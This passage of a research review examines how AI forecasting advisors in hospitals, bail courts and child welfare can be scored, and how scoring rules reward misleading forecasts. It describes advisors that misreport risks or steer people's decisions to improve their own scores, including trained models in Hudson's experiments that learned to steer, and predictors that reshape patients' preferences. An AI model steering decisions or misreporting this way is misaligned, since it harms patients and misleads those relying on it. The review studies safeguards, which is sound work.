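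Developers could give up symmetry and reward the advisor for good outcomes. Suppose it scores 1 for each patient who survives and 0 for each who dies. Its expected score is 0.7 if the clinicians give intensive care and 0.1 if they withdraw it, so it no longer gains by hiding the benefit of care. But the reported numbers affect this score only through the clinicians' choice of treatment, so a report of 0.1 and 0.2 would score as well as the truth. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small reward for accuracy. The two treatments differ by 0.6 in expected survival, so adding 0.5 times an accuracy score between 0 and 1 can never give the worse treatment a higher total. With 1 minus the Brier loss as the accuracy score, the honest report scores 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 1.095, while the report of 0.95 and 0.9 scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.555.

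This requires the developers to say how good every outcome is, which is easy for survival and death but hard for most questions people would ask a powerful AI. Hudson adds that it can fail if the outcome changes the person's preferences or their ability to report them. It also gives the advisor a stake in what happens, which the oracle proposals were meant to avoid.

The two-patient score, which estimates the gap between a forecast and the risk that follows, removes the reward for predictability but doesn't by itself give the advisor a reason to tell the truth about intensive care. The honest report and the report of 0.95 and 0.9 both have an expected score of zero.

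For an advisor that only fits past records, conditioning on the decision also simplifies retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining gives the correct forecast if forecast-invariance holds and every decision keeps occurring. A single-number forecast under the rescue rule would instead alternate forever. But if the clinicians always choose the treatment with the lower stated risk, the other treatment disappears from the records, and the second condition fails. Suppose a model trained on too few cases wrongly estimates the risk with intensive care at 0.95. The clinicians stop giving intensive care, so there are no new cases to correct the estimate.

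### Taking every decision some of the time

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same difficulty in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, and the organiser then chooses one and pays traders according to how much they improved its forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who must hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. One trader knows that A's true chance is 70%. If the trader reports this honestly, the manager still hires B, and the trader earns nothing. The trader earns more by also pushing B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A and pays for the improvement in A's forecast.

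Unlike the ward's advisor, this trader wants the manager to choose the option on which the trader can profit from private knowledge, whether or not that option's result is easy to predict.

The solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide each score by that chance. On the ward, the clinicians could follow the lower forecast 99% of the time and, in a random 1% of cases, do the opposite. If the ward takes decision a with probability d_a, the expected loss is

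Σ d_a × (1/d_a) × (loss for decision a) = Σ (loss for decision a).

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor's expected total loss is the same as if the ward could test both forecasts on every patient, and the advisor gains nothing by changing the decision. The honest report has an expected weighted loss of 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. Reporting 0.95 and 0.9 adds 0.65² for the false forecast, raising the loss to 0.7225.

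Random choice is not enough without the weighting. If the ward doesn't divide by the probabilities, the expected loss is about 0.209 for honesty and only 0.095 for the lie, because the 1% of cases that expose the lie have so little weight.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market cannot avoid this risk, because a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option always has a positive probability of being chosen. Among 10,000 ward patients, the scheme would take intensive care away from 100 people at random, and about 90 of them would die, compared with 30 if they had received it. Randomly erasing forecasts would withhold some advice from patients rather than sometimes denying them the better treatment.

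The ward could reduce the probability to one in a million, but it would then have to multiply the score for that rare case by a million. The most it might have to pay grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so a fixed budget sets a minimum probability. If the largest unweighted payment for an option is 1 and the budget is 50, the ward has to take that option at least 2% of the time. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves this financial risk from the market's creator to a third party, but the risk to the patients would remain.

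People would also have to keep their promise to choose at random. A manager who has just learned that B is faster has a strong reason to hire B, and Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to risk hiring A isn't credible. Hudson points out that a human decision-maker may not know the exact probabilities used in the formula, and that very small probabilities require enormous amounts of training data.

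### Two advisors in competition

Hudson's joint scoring rule avoids the need to choose bad options at random. Two advisors forecast the result of every decision. Each advisor's score is its rival's loss minus its own, so the two scores always add up to zero.

Suppose that the ward takes a decision with true risk q, for which the advisor forecast p₁ and its rival forecast p₂. With the Brier loss, the advisor's expected score is

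[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which rewarded the single advisor for making outcomes predictable, appears in both losses, so it cancels. If the ward switches to a treatment with a more predictable result, the rival benefits exactly as much as the advisor.

Cancelling this term alone doesn't stop the two advisors from telling the same lie and both scoring zero, so the clinicians also need a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, they use the more favourable forecast for each treatment, then choose the treatment that looks best. Each pair in the table shows the stated risk with intensive care, then without it.

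| Advisor's forecasts | Rival's forecasts | Clinicians' decision | Advisor's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.9 | give care | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.9 | give care | −0.42 |
| 0.95 and 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.9 | withdraw care | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.9 | give care | 0.42 |

If its rival is honest, an advisor that lies about intensive care loses 0.42 and doesn't change the decision. If both lie, either one can gain 0.42 by telling the truth, because the clinicians will believe the lower risk estimate and give intensive care, and the result will expose the other's error. So the shared lie isn't an equilibrium, a situation in which neither advisor can gain by changing its own report.

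The advisors might instead agree to make withdrawal look safe by both reporting 0.3 with intensive care and 0.1 without, which leads the clinicians to withdraw care. If one advisor corrects 0.1 to 0.9, the clinicians still act on the other's 0.1, and the honest advisor gains 0.64. Hudson proves more generally that in every equilibrium the person takes the best decision and both advisors forecast its result correctly. Another theorem shows that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this for every set of preferences. Hudson concludes that developers have to build the incentive deliberately, because it is unlikely to arise by accident.

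The guarantee is weaker for decisions that people don't take. On the ward, both advisors could forecast 0.3 with intensive care and anything from just above 0.3 to 1 without it. The clinicians would give intensive care, and neither advisor could gain by changing its report. The clinicians would learn which treatment is better but not by how much. The size of the difference matters if intensive care is scarce or causes suffering.

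Hudson offers two ways to strengthen the incentive. The first is for the clinicians to always choose a treatment on which the advisors disagree, if there is one, which makes every false forecast risky. But then a small chance difference between the advisors' numbers could decide the treatment, regardless of what is good for the patient. The second way is safer, and is to choose at random only among acceptable options. Suppose the clinicians would also accept a three-day trial of intensive care, with a risk of 0.35. They could choose the trial for 5% of patients and full care for the rest, and never withdraw care. Both advisors would then have to be honest about the two options in use. Chen and colleagues' method would also require the ward to withdraw care from some patients.

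Competition also makes a long list of decisions manageable. The person can split the list in half, ask both advisors to forecast the result of choosing from each half, keep the better half and repeat. With 1,000 treatment plans, this takes about ten comparisons. One comparison can be enough if the person first asks another advisor which plan they will end up choosing, then compares that plan with all the others together.

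All these proofs assume that the two advisors know the same true probabilities. Without that assumption, the problem of the two developers returns. Suppose the true risk is 0.3 with intensive care and 0.9 without. One advisor knows this, but its rival sincerely believes the risks are 0.5 and 0.45. If the better-informed advisor reports honestly, the clinicians choose care and the advisor earns 0.2² = 0.04. If it reports 0.5 and 0.9 instead, the most favourable forecasts are 0.5 with care and 0.45 without, so the clinicians withdraw care and the advisor earns 0.45² = 0.2025. It earns more by misreporting because the clinicians then choose the option about which its rival is most wrong.

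Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, as they did in the experiments. These used an artificial world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the training signal pass through the decision, so that a model could learn to improve its score by influencing the choice.

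Models with no protection learned to steer. Their forecasts for the chosen action became the most accurate of any group, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson tried two forms of competition. In one, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, the same model produced two slightly different forecasts through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. With both forms, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving, and the differences from the unprotected models were statistically significant.

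For retraining models that had already learned to steer, competition worked better than removing the incentive only when dropout made the two forecasts differ. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive, because the training signals were nearly the same. Hudson suspects that when forecasts differ, the more accurate forecaster benefits if the decision-maker picks the disputed action, so the model learns from actions it had been steering away from. The same incentive led the ward to withdraw care in the example above, but here it supplied useful training data.

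The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more competitors, trained the model on historical data first, or restricted the choice to the better half of the actions. But dropout creates only small disagreements inside one model, so the experiments provide little evidence about two companies' advisors with different patient records.

### Decisions taken and decisions imposed

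"The risk with intensive care" can mean the death rate among patients with a given record whose clinicians choose intensive care, or the death rate if every patient with that record received it. The two rates have been equal on the ward so far because the clinicians knew nothing relevant beyond the features x. In practice, clinicians usually know more, since they can see the patient.

Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with the same record look frail at the bedside, but the record doesn't mention frailty. The risks are as follows.

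| Patients | With intensive care | Without intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 who look robust | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 20 who look frail | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| All 100 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

When the clinicians decide for themselves, they continue intensive care for robust patients and withdraw it from frail ones. The ward's records show a death rate of 0.20 with intensive care and 0.98 without. These rates are correct forecasts as long as the clinicians make the decisions. If someone imposed the decisions regardless of frailty, the rates would be 0.30 and 0.90. Intensive care would reduce the risk of death by 60 percentage points for the average patient and by 28 for a frail one, but the records make the reduction look like 78.

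If the clinicians trust the forecast of 0.20 and give intensive care to everyone, 30 patients in 100 die, so following the forecast makes it wrong. The advice changes which patients the clinicians treat, and the death rate among treated patients depends on who they are. Private information can therefore also make forecast-invariance fail, even if advice acts only through the decision.

The difference also matters for a single patient. For a frail patient whose risk of death with care is 0.70, the forecast of 0.20 is too low because it is the death rate for patients who looked robust. The imposed forecast of 0.30 is also too low, but it describes the average patient with this record, and the clinician can see that this patient is worse off than average and adjust it upwards.

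Scoring against ordinary records rewards forecasts that match the outcomes of the decisions actually taken. Among the 80 treated patients, a report of 0.20 has a Brier loss of 0.16 and a report of 0.30 has a loss of 0.17. Competition between advisors doesn't correct this. If the clinicians overrule the advice whenever a patient looks frail, two advisors that both know this will both report 0.20. Hudson's proofs avoid the problem by assuming that the person deciding applies a fixed rule to the forecasts and uses no other knowledge. Boeken and colleagues avoid it by assuming that no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome.

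Random assignment makes the two forecasts equal, because frail and robust patients then have the same chance of each treatment. The weighted scheme from Chen and colleagues does this as a side effect. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* assumes training data in which decisions were assigned uniformly at random, and proves that developers can use such data to train a single predictor for many goals. For each goal in a list fixed in advance, decisions based on the predictor's forecasts are nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class. A ward that wants the fewest deaths and a ward that also counts the burden of treatment could therefore use the same predictor. Hospitals and courts rarely assign decisions at random, so anyone who estimates such forecasts from their records has to account for what the doctors and judges knew.

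## What do deployed risk models show about the choice of target?

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. Doctors could use these predictions to decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. Although asthma is a lung disease, a history of it lowered the predicted risk, because doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than pneumonia patients in general. Zezulka and Genin (2025) use a version of this case in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* to ask what a risk model should predict.

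Some invented numbers show how the treatment gets into the forecast. (They assume that within each group, the choice to admit a patient is unrelated to anything else that affects the risk.)

| Patients | Risk if admitted | Risk if sent home | Share admitted | Death rate in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With asthma | 0.05 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.06 |
| Without asthma | 0.08 | 0.12 | 50% | 0.10 |

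A model fitted to these records predicts a risk of 0.06 for patients with asthma and 0.10 for the others, and both are correct forecasts of the unadvised outcome. If the hospital then admits only patients with a predicted risk above 0.08, it sends everyone with asthma home, and 25 in 100 of them die instead of 6. The forecast of 0.06 already included the benefit of the treatment that the hospital used it to ration. A model that predicted the risk at home would have given 0.25 and 0.12, which puts the asthma patients first.

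### Predicting what happens if nobody investigates

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive over four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to open an investigation, or "screen in" the case. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied over 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each call came with more than 1,000 features, including the type of allegation, the worker's own ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone involved.

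Two models predicted whether the hotline would receive another referral within six months. The "observational" model learned from all the calls. The "counterfactual" model learned only from calls that workers had screened out, so it estimates the risk if nobody investigates. Its estimate is an action-conditional forecast for one decision, screening out the call.

Using the screened-out calls to make predictions about all calls requires three assumptions. Investigating one family must not affect the outcome for another. Workers must screen out at least some calls of every kind. The features must include everything that influenced both the worker's decision and the family's risk, and no data can confirm that they do.

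The outcome also has to be one that the agency can observe without an investigation. Earlier models predicted whether the agency would place a child outside the home. Placement happens only after an investigation, so the records can't show how often the agency would have placed a child if it had investigated the other calls.

Developers usually test a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened, and this test favoured the observational model. Investigations and the services that followed had reduced the risk for many families, so a correct forecast of their risk without help looked too high. In the pneumonia example, a model that correctly gives asthma patients a 25% risk at home would seem to overestimate their risk about fourfold, because 6% of them died in the records.

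Coston and her co-authors confirmed that the test misleads by using 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew both possible outcomes. Treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome by 90%. Without it, 40% of the cases would have gone badly, but only 17% did, because 55% received treatment. The observational model again matched the observed outcomes better, although the counterfactual model was better at predicting the untreated risk.

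For the real calls, nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. The researchers therefore used doubly robust estimation, which combines two models. One estimates the risk m without an investigation, and the other estimates the probability e that a worker screens out a call of this kind. An investigated call counts as m. A screened-out call with outcome y counts as

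m + (y − m)/e.

Suppose m is 0.4 and e is 0.25. A screened-out call counts as 2.8 if there is another referral and as −1.2 if there isn't, while an investigated call counts as 0.4. Although 2.8 and −1.2 can't be probabilities, the values for all calls average out to the true risk if either m or e is correct.

By this estimate, the counterfactual model was well calibrated (its stated risks matched the actual frequencies), and the observational model underestimated the risk. But the estimate depends on the same assumption about the features, so Coston and colleagues also looked at what social workers decided later. If the county still screened in half of its calls but let a model choose them, the counterfactual model would screen in 73% of the cases in which social workers later placed a child outside the home, and the observational model would screen in just over half.

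The counterfactual model was better than the observational model at ranking the investigated cases by their chance of a placement. Its AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case that led to a placement than to one that didn't, was 0.62. The observational model scored 0.48, slightly worse than random guessing. All these comparisons assume that social workers are good judges of risk, so they can't show that either model would improve on the workers' judgement.

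The choice of target also affects which models look fair. Coston and her co-authors imagine a school that offers tutoring while the girls have sports practice. Every student who gets a tutor passes. If a model perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor, some of the boys it flags will get tutoring and pass, so the model will seem to raise more false alarms about boys than about girls. In the county's data, the counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated by race when the researchers used observed outcomes, because workers were more likely to investigate cases involving Black families. By the doubly robust estimate, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

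### When the model knows less than the person deciding

The data on past calls included the allegations, but a deployed model may not have them when it makes a prediction. The county's software could not process a conversation during the call. An agency may also forbid a model to use race, even if race influenced past decisions, or insist on a simple model with few inputs. In *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) studied this situation, in which the training data include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, but the deployed model can't use all of it.

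The usual practice is to drop the unavailable features and train on the cases that received the decision in question. On the intensive care ward, where clinicians could see frailty that was missing from the record, this practice made the forecast with care 0.20 instead of 0.30.

The simpler of the two remedies in the paper works in two stages:

1. Fit a model to the cases that received the decision, using every recorded factor.
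2. Apply this model to all past cases, then train a second model to predict its estimates from only the features available in live use.

Suppose the ward's nurses had written down which patients were frail, and a few frail patients had received intensive care. The first stage would estimate the risk with intensive care as 0.20 for robust patients and 0.70 for frail ones. The second would average these estimates over everyone with the same record, giving 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30. The deployed advisor would then report the correct risk without needing to know who is frail.

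The other remedy adds the doubly robust correction to the first stage. Its extra error then depends on the product of the errors in the outcome model and the decision model, so it can be small even if one of the models is fairly inaccurate.

The researchers tested both remedies on over 30,000 Allegheny County calls. The task was to predict which families would be offered services if a worker investigated, without giving the deployed model the allegations or the family's race. The estimated squared error was 0.290 for the usual practice, 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the doubly robust one. The improvement is statistically significant, but the forecasts are still weak, because always predicting 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome would give an error of 0.25.

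In the simulations, the usual practice did well when the missing features mattered little, and sometimes did best, because it requires fewer estimates. A ward or an agency will rarely know in advance how much those features matter. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends the approach to give a range for each person's outcome instead of a single estimate. The guarantees for these ranges also depend on causal assumptions that data cannot test.

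### A harmful model can become more accurate

Checking accuracy after deployment would expose the mistake about asthma, because the model predicts that 6 in 100 of these patients will die, and 25 in 100 do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that other harmful models pass such a check.

In one example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the centre reserves treatment for patients likely to survive that long. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre keeps treating patients who gain little and stops treating those who would benefit.

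Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours. Radiotherapy makes no difference to them, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Treat only if predicted survival exceeds 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

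The model now ranks patients better because the group it predicted would do badly does even worse. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This definition is looser than requiring a fixed point, because the model meets it even though its figure of 40% for fast-growing tumours is no longer correct.

The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. If the model predicts the probability of a good outcome, such as survival, and treatment never makes that outcome less likely, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the old policy treated everyone and the patients who lose treatment would have benefited from it. Both conclusions hold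 regardless of how well the model ranked patients before deployment.

AUC can also rise when a new policy helps patients. If the centre had treated nobody before, and treatment helped patients with slow-growing tumours, the new policy would improve outcomes for the group that was already better off. That would widen the gap between the groups and raise the AUC.

A useful model can also seem to deteriorate when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model divides patients into two equal groups with heart attack risks of 0.4 and 0.1, and doctors start giving the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 0.15. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only AUC might withdraw the model even though it was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

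Calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was good. The cancer model says 40% and 20% survive, while the heart attack model says 40% and 15% have an attack. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes no one's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. So a model that passes both tests has done nothing useful. (A model retrained after deployment can be calibrated on its new data and still be harmful, like the advisor that settled at 0.9 on the futility ward.)

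The numerical experiments also produced harmful, self-fulfilling models with ordinary treatment effects, and in some cases AUC rose by more than 0.1. The theorems don't cover models with many features or hospitals whose past treatment varied between patients.

They recommend monitoring how treatment and patient outcomes change after deployment, although other changes over the same period can distort a before-and-after comparison of outcomes. The best evidence would come from a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and not to the rest. They found that American and European medicines regulators' plans for monitoring such models concentrated on predictive performance, which can't distinguish the cancer model from a good one.

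### Recovering the outcome without the advisor

A risk model that prevents bad outcomes can also make the data used to retrain it misleading. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates a system that raises an alarm when the predicted risk exceeds 0.5. People respond to the alarm in a way that always prevents the bad outcome. About half of the cases go badly before deployment, and about 3% do once the system is in use. When the model is retrained on the new records, in which the high-risk cases all turned out well, it stops raising alarms for such cases, and the share of bad outcomes returns to about half.

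To prevent this, Boeken and his co-authors propose that the system keep predicting the outcome that would occur if it weren't in use. They call this the baseline predictor, and its target is the unadvised outcome. Randomly withholding some forecasts would supply the data for it, but they want to avoid doing that in high-stakes settings.

Records from after deployment are not enough on their own to show what clinicians would have done without advice. If the ward's clinicians read a forecast of 0.42 and keep everyone in intensive care, the records contain 30 deaths per 100 patients, whether the clinicians would otherwise have withdrawn care from 20% of patients or from half.

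The missing information is what the clinicians would have decided. The ward could ask them to write down their intended treatment before they see the forecast, then show it to them and let them make the real decision. The baseline predictor is then

P(Y(none) = 1) = Σ P(A(none) = a) × P(Y = 1 | A = a, advisor in use),

where the sum runs over the possible decisions a, and all the probabilities are for patients with the same features x. If 80% of clinicians intend to continue care and the death rate for each treatment hasn't changed, the result is again 0.42. Every patient's clinician still receives the forecast.

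The same method can test a system before anyone relies on it. One doctor sees the forecast and says what treatment they would prescribe, while a second doctor, who hasn't seen it, chooses the treatment the patient receives. The researchers can then combine the first doctor's answers with the death rates for each treatment to estimate the death rate if the system were deployed. They could compare a retrained model with its predecessor in the same way, which in the simulation would have given the developers reason not to deploy the retrained one.

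The formula works only if the advice affects the outcome solely through variables that the researchers measure. On the ward, they would have to measure the treatment and anything else that influences both the treatment and the patient's risk. Suppose clinicians acting alone would withdraw care only from the 20% of patients who look frail. The true unadvised risk is then 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.356. If half the clinicians respond to the forecast by withdrawing care regardless of frailty, the records still show rates of 0.3 and 0.9, and a calculation that ignored frailty would give 0.42.

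Clinicians who use the advisor must still sometimes choose each treatment they would have chosen without it. If they keep everyone in intensive care after reading a forecast of 0.42, the new records contain nothing about patients outside intensive care. The method also assumes that people would do what they say they intend to do, but a busy clinician who knows a forecast is coming may not think hard before stating an intention.

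Even a perfectly recovered baseline can be the wrong target. For pneumonia patients with asthma, the baseline predictor is 0.06, the same number that misled the doctors. Boeken and colleagues prove that the baseline predictor makes the best alarm when nobody takes the protective action unless the system prompts them. In that case, the outcome without the system is also the outcome without treatment, so they and Coston would recommend the same number. Doctors were already treating the asthma patients without being prompted, so the two numbers differ, and Coston's target would be 0.25.

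### A randomised trial with judges

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Kosuke Imai and his co-authors report an experiment that can measure how advice affects decisions. They ran it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The researchers computed this recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in randomly selected cases.

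| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and algorithm agree | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chooses a signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chooses cash bail, algorithm a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge still disagreed in about a quarter of the cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% of cases without the recommendation to 25.6% with it.

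To test whether decisions improved, the researchers had to define a correct decision. They counted cash bail as correct if the person would have missed court or committed a crime if released on a signature bond, and as a mistake otherwise. But when the judge requires cash bail, nobody sees what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's mistakes in the two groups without knowing how many people would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases and the same unknown number, N, of such people. Without the recommendation, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of them and to 150 people who go on to offend. The judge has then been too lenient 150 times and too harsh N − 600 times, which makes N − 450 mistakes in total. If the figures with the recommendation are 610 and 140, the judge is too lenient 140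 times and too harsh N − 610 times, which makes N − 470. The total is 20 lower, whatever N is.

This reasoning holds only if the recommendation affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision, so the arrested person wasn't told whether the judge had seen a recommendation.

In the interim data, the judge and the algorithm agreed more often, but the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the rate of mistakes stayed the same.

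The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for that comparison. The range was narrow enough to show that following the algorithm every time would have produced significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crimes. The algorithm would have required cash bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse decisions, although that model dates from 2024 or earlier.

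These results come from one county and one scoring system. A simple count of mistakes also gives an unnecessary demand for bail the same weight as a violent crime. The researchers' method can also weight the two mistakes differently, but somebody has to choose the weights.

### Can a forecast be free of values?

The bail recommendation already included a choice of this kind, because its formula accounted for how much risk the county would tolerate. Zezulka and Genin think predictions should leave such choices to the people who use them. They defend a version of the value-free ideal, in which scientists supply facts and others judge what is desirable. They argue that this is possible only if the prediction has the right target.

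One example is based on an Austrian employment service that predicted who would be out of work for a long time. Caseworkers have a limited number of training places. "Hawks" want to give them to people at moderate risk because they think training people at high risk is a waste, while "doves" want to help the people at highest risk first. A forecast of observed outcomes appears to support the hawks, since the people it rates as high-risk did badly in the past.

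But the researchers had found in Swiss data that caseworkers were less likely to assign high-risk workers to the most effective programmes, although those workers stood to gain the most. When they estimated each person's outcome with and without training, they found that giving places to those at highest risk would narrow the gap between men and women without increasing long-term unemployment overall. Hawks and doves could both accept that policy, but the researchers could not have identified it from a single risk score for each person.

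"This worker is high risk" is ambiguous. A dove may take it to mean that the worker will stay unemployed unless someone helps, and a hawk that the worker will stay unemployed whatever anyone does. A model fitted to past outcomes instead predicts what will happen if caseworkers carry on as before, so it isn't much help to a caseworker who is deciding whether to do something different.

Zezulka and Genin therefore want the model to predict the outcome under each available decision. Suppose training would cut one worker's risk from 0.9 to 0.7 and another's from 0.5 to 0.2. A dove, who puts need first, would train the first worker, and a hawk, who puts benefit first, would train the second. Both can use the same four predictions to see what would be lost under the other's choice. A model trained to pick the hundred neediest people, or the hundred who would benefit most, can't settle their disagreement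 because its target already reflects one side's priority.

They also reject forecasts that account for the forecast's own effect on the outcome. To be accurate about asthma patients, such a forecast might have to rate them as medium-risk, so that doctors give them middling care and they have middling outcomes. Nor do they think modellers should choose whichever forecast has the best effects. In an invented example, modellers want hawkish caseworkers to give more training places to women, so they label more women as moderate-risk. The caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, stop trusting them and reserve the places for people rated low-risk, who are more often men.

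Many philosophers of science argue that values can't be kept out of predictions, because a scientist must consider how much harm a mistake would do before deciding what to claim. Zezulka and Genin reply that considering the harm of mistakes is too weak a safeguard when predictions affect outcomes, because a correct prediction can also do harm. For example, caseworkers might deny someone training because of a high predicted risk of unemployment, and that person might then stay unemployed, as predicted.

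Forecasts of observed outcomes also reflect the values of past decision-makers, because they assume that people will keep deciding the same way. Forecasts of the outcome under each possible decision avoid this, so Zezulka and Genin think people can judge them mainly by their accuracy. Modellers must still choose which decisions to include and which outcome to measure, and those choices also involve values. In Allegheny County, for example, another call to the hotline is an imperfect measure of harm to a child.

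The argument also assumes that the forecasts don't change how well each option works. Zezulka and Genin consider this realistic when the people who decide don't also provide the training or treatment, and when they keep the forecasts private or communicate them carefully. A caseworker who assigns people to a course meets the first condition, but the clinicians on the ward don't, because they give the treatment as well as choose it.

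The best argument for predicting observed outcomes is that people can check the predictions. If an advisor predicts that 30% of patients will die and 50% do, everyone can see the error. An error about how patients would have fared under a treatment they didn't receive can last for years. In the ward where clinicians could see frailty, collecting more records would only have reproduced the exaggerated estimate of the benefit of intensive care. A hospital estimating how many beds it will need next month also has to predict what will happen, including what its doctors will do.

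For some decisions, the two targets are the same. A weather forecast helps people decide whether to take an umbrella, and the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Economists call such decisions prediction policy problems. Zezulka and Genin report that the philosophers Grote and Buchholz recommend standard forecasts because outcomes under each decision are so hard to estimate. Zezulka and Genin accept that such forecasts can sometimes guide decisions well, but cite case studies by Sharma and Wilder in which estimating the outcome of each decision directly was usually more effective. They say it is an empirical question how often a standard forecast would lead people to the wrong decision, and they don't try to answer it.

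## What if the quantity predicted is the human's own decision?

An advisor can predict what the clinicians will decide, or what they would approve of, and recommend it, instead of forecasting what will happen to the patient. An advisor that only recommends what people would have done anyway shouldn't do much worse than they would. The safety of this approach therefore depends on whether the advisor predicts the decisions people make after reading its advice or the ones they would make without it.

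### Recommendations that confirm themselves

Suppose the ward's clinicians always follow the advisor's recommendation. The advisor then predicts every decision correctly, whether it recommends intensive care for everyone, recommends withdrawing care from everyone, or tosses a coin for each patient. Between 30 and 90 patients in 100 die, depending on which of these it does. Every recommendation is a fixed point, so the advisor's accuracy measures only how reliably the clinicians follow its advice.

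Accuracy can also mislead when people follow most of the advice. Say the clinicians follow 95% of recommendations to withdraw care, because they worry about prolonging futile treatment, but only 70% of recommendations to give it. When they don't follow a recommendation, they decide as they would have without advice, which means giving care 80% of the time. A recommendation to withdraw then matches the decision in 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 96% of cases, and a recommendation to give care matches it in 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 94%. If developers reward the advisor for matching the decision, it will recommend withdrawal for everyone. About 88 patients in 100 will die, compared with 42 without an advisor.

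Developers can avoid this by scoring the advisor on decisions made without its advice. They can collect these by withholding some recommendations at random or by asking clinicians which treatment they intend before showing them the recommendation. Always recommending care would then be right 80% of the time, and always recommending withdrawal 20%. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm more often after seeing its recommendation. Only the lower rate, from cases where the judge saw no recommendation, measures how well the algorithm matches the judge's own decisions.

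### Predicting what a patient would want

An unconscious patient can't say which treatment they prefer. Most have left no written instructions, and relatives can't reliably guess what they would want. Some researchers have therefore proposed patient preference predictors, models that estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Sharadin argues in *Predicting and Preferring* that such a model could become more accurate by changing what patients want.

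In his example, a model called Happy Patient predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The patient says she prefers surgery. To protect the model's accuracy score, the doctor shows her statistics about deaths during surgery and gruesome pictures of operations that went wrong. Nobody would accept this from a doctor. But a prediction can have a similar effect without the doctor, because telling people that they prefer something makes them somewhat more likely to prefer it. Systems that recommend music and films already benefit from this, because they show people more of what they predict people will like, and people tend to grow fonder of things they see often.

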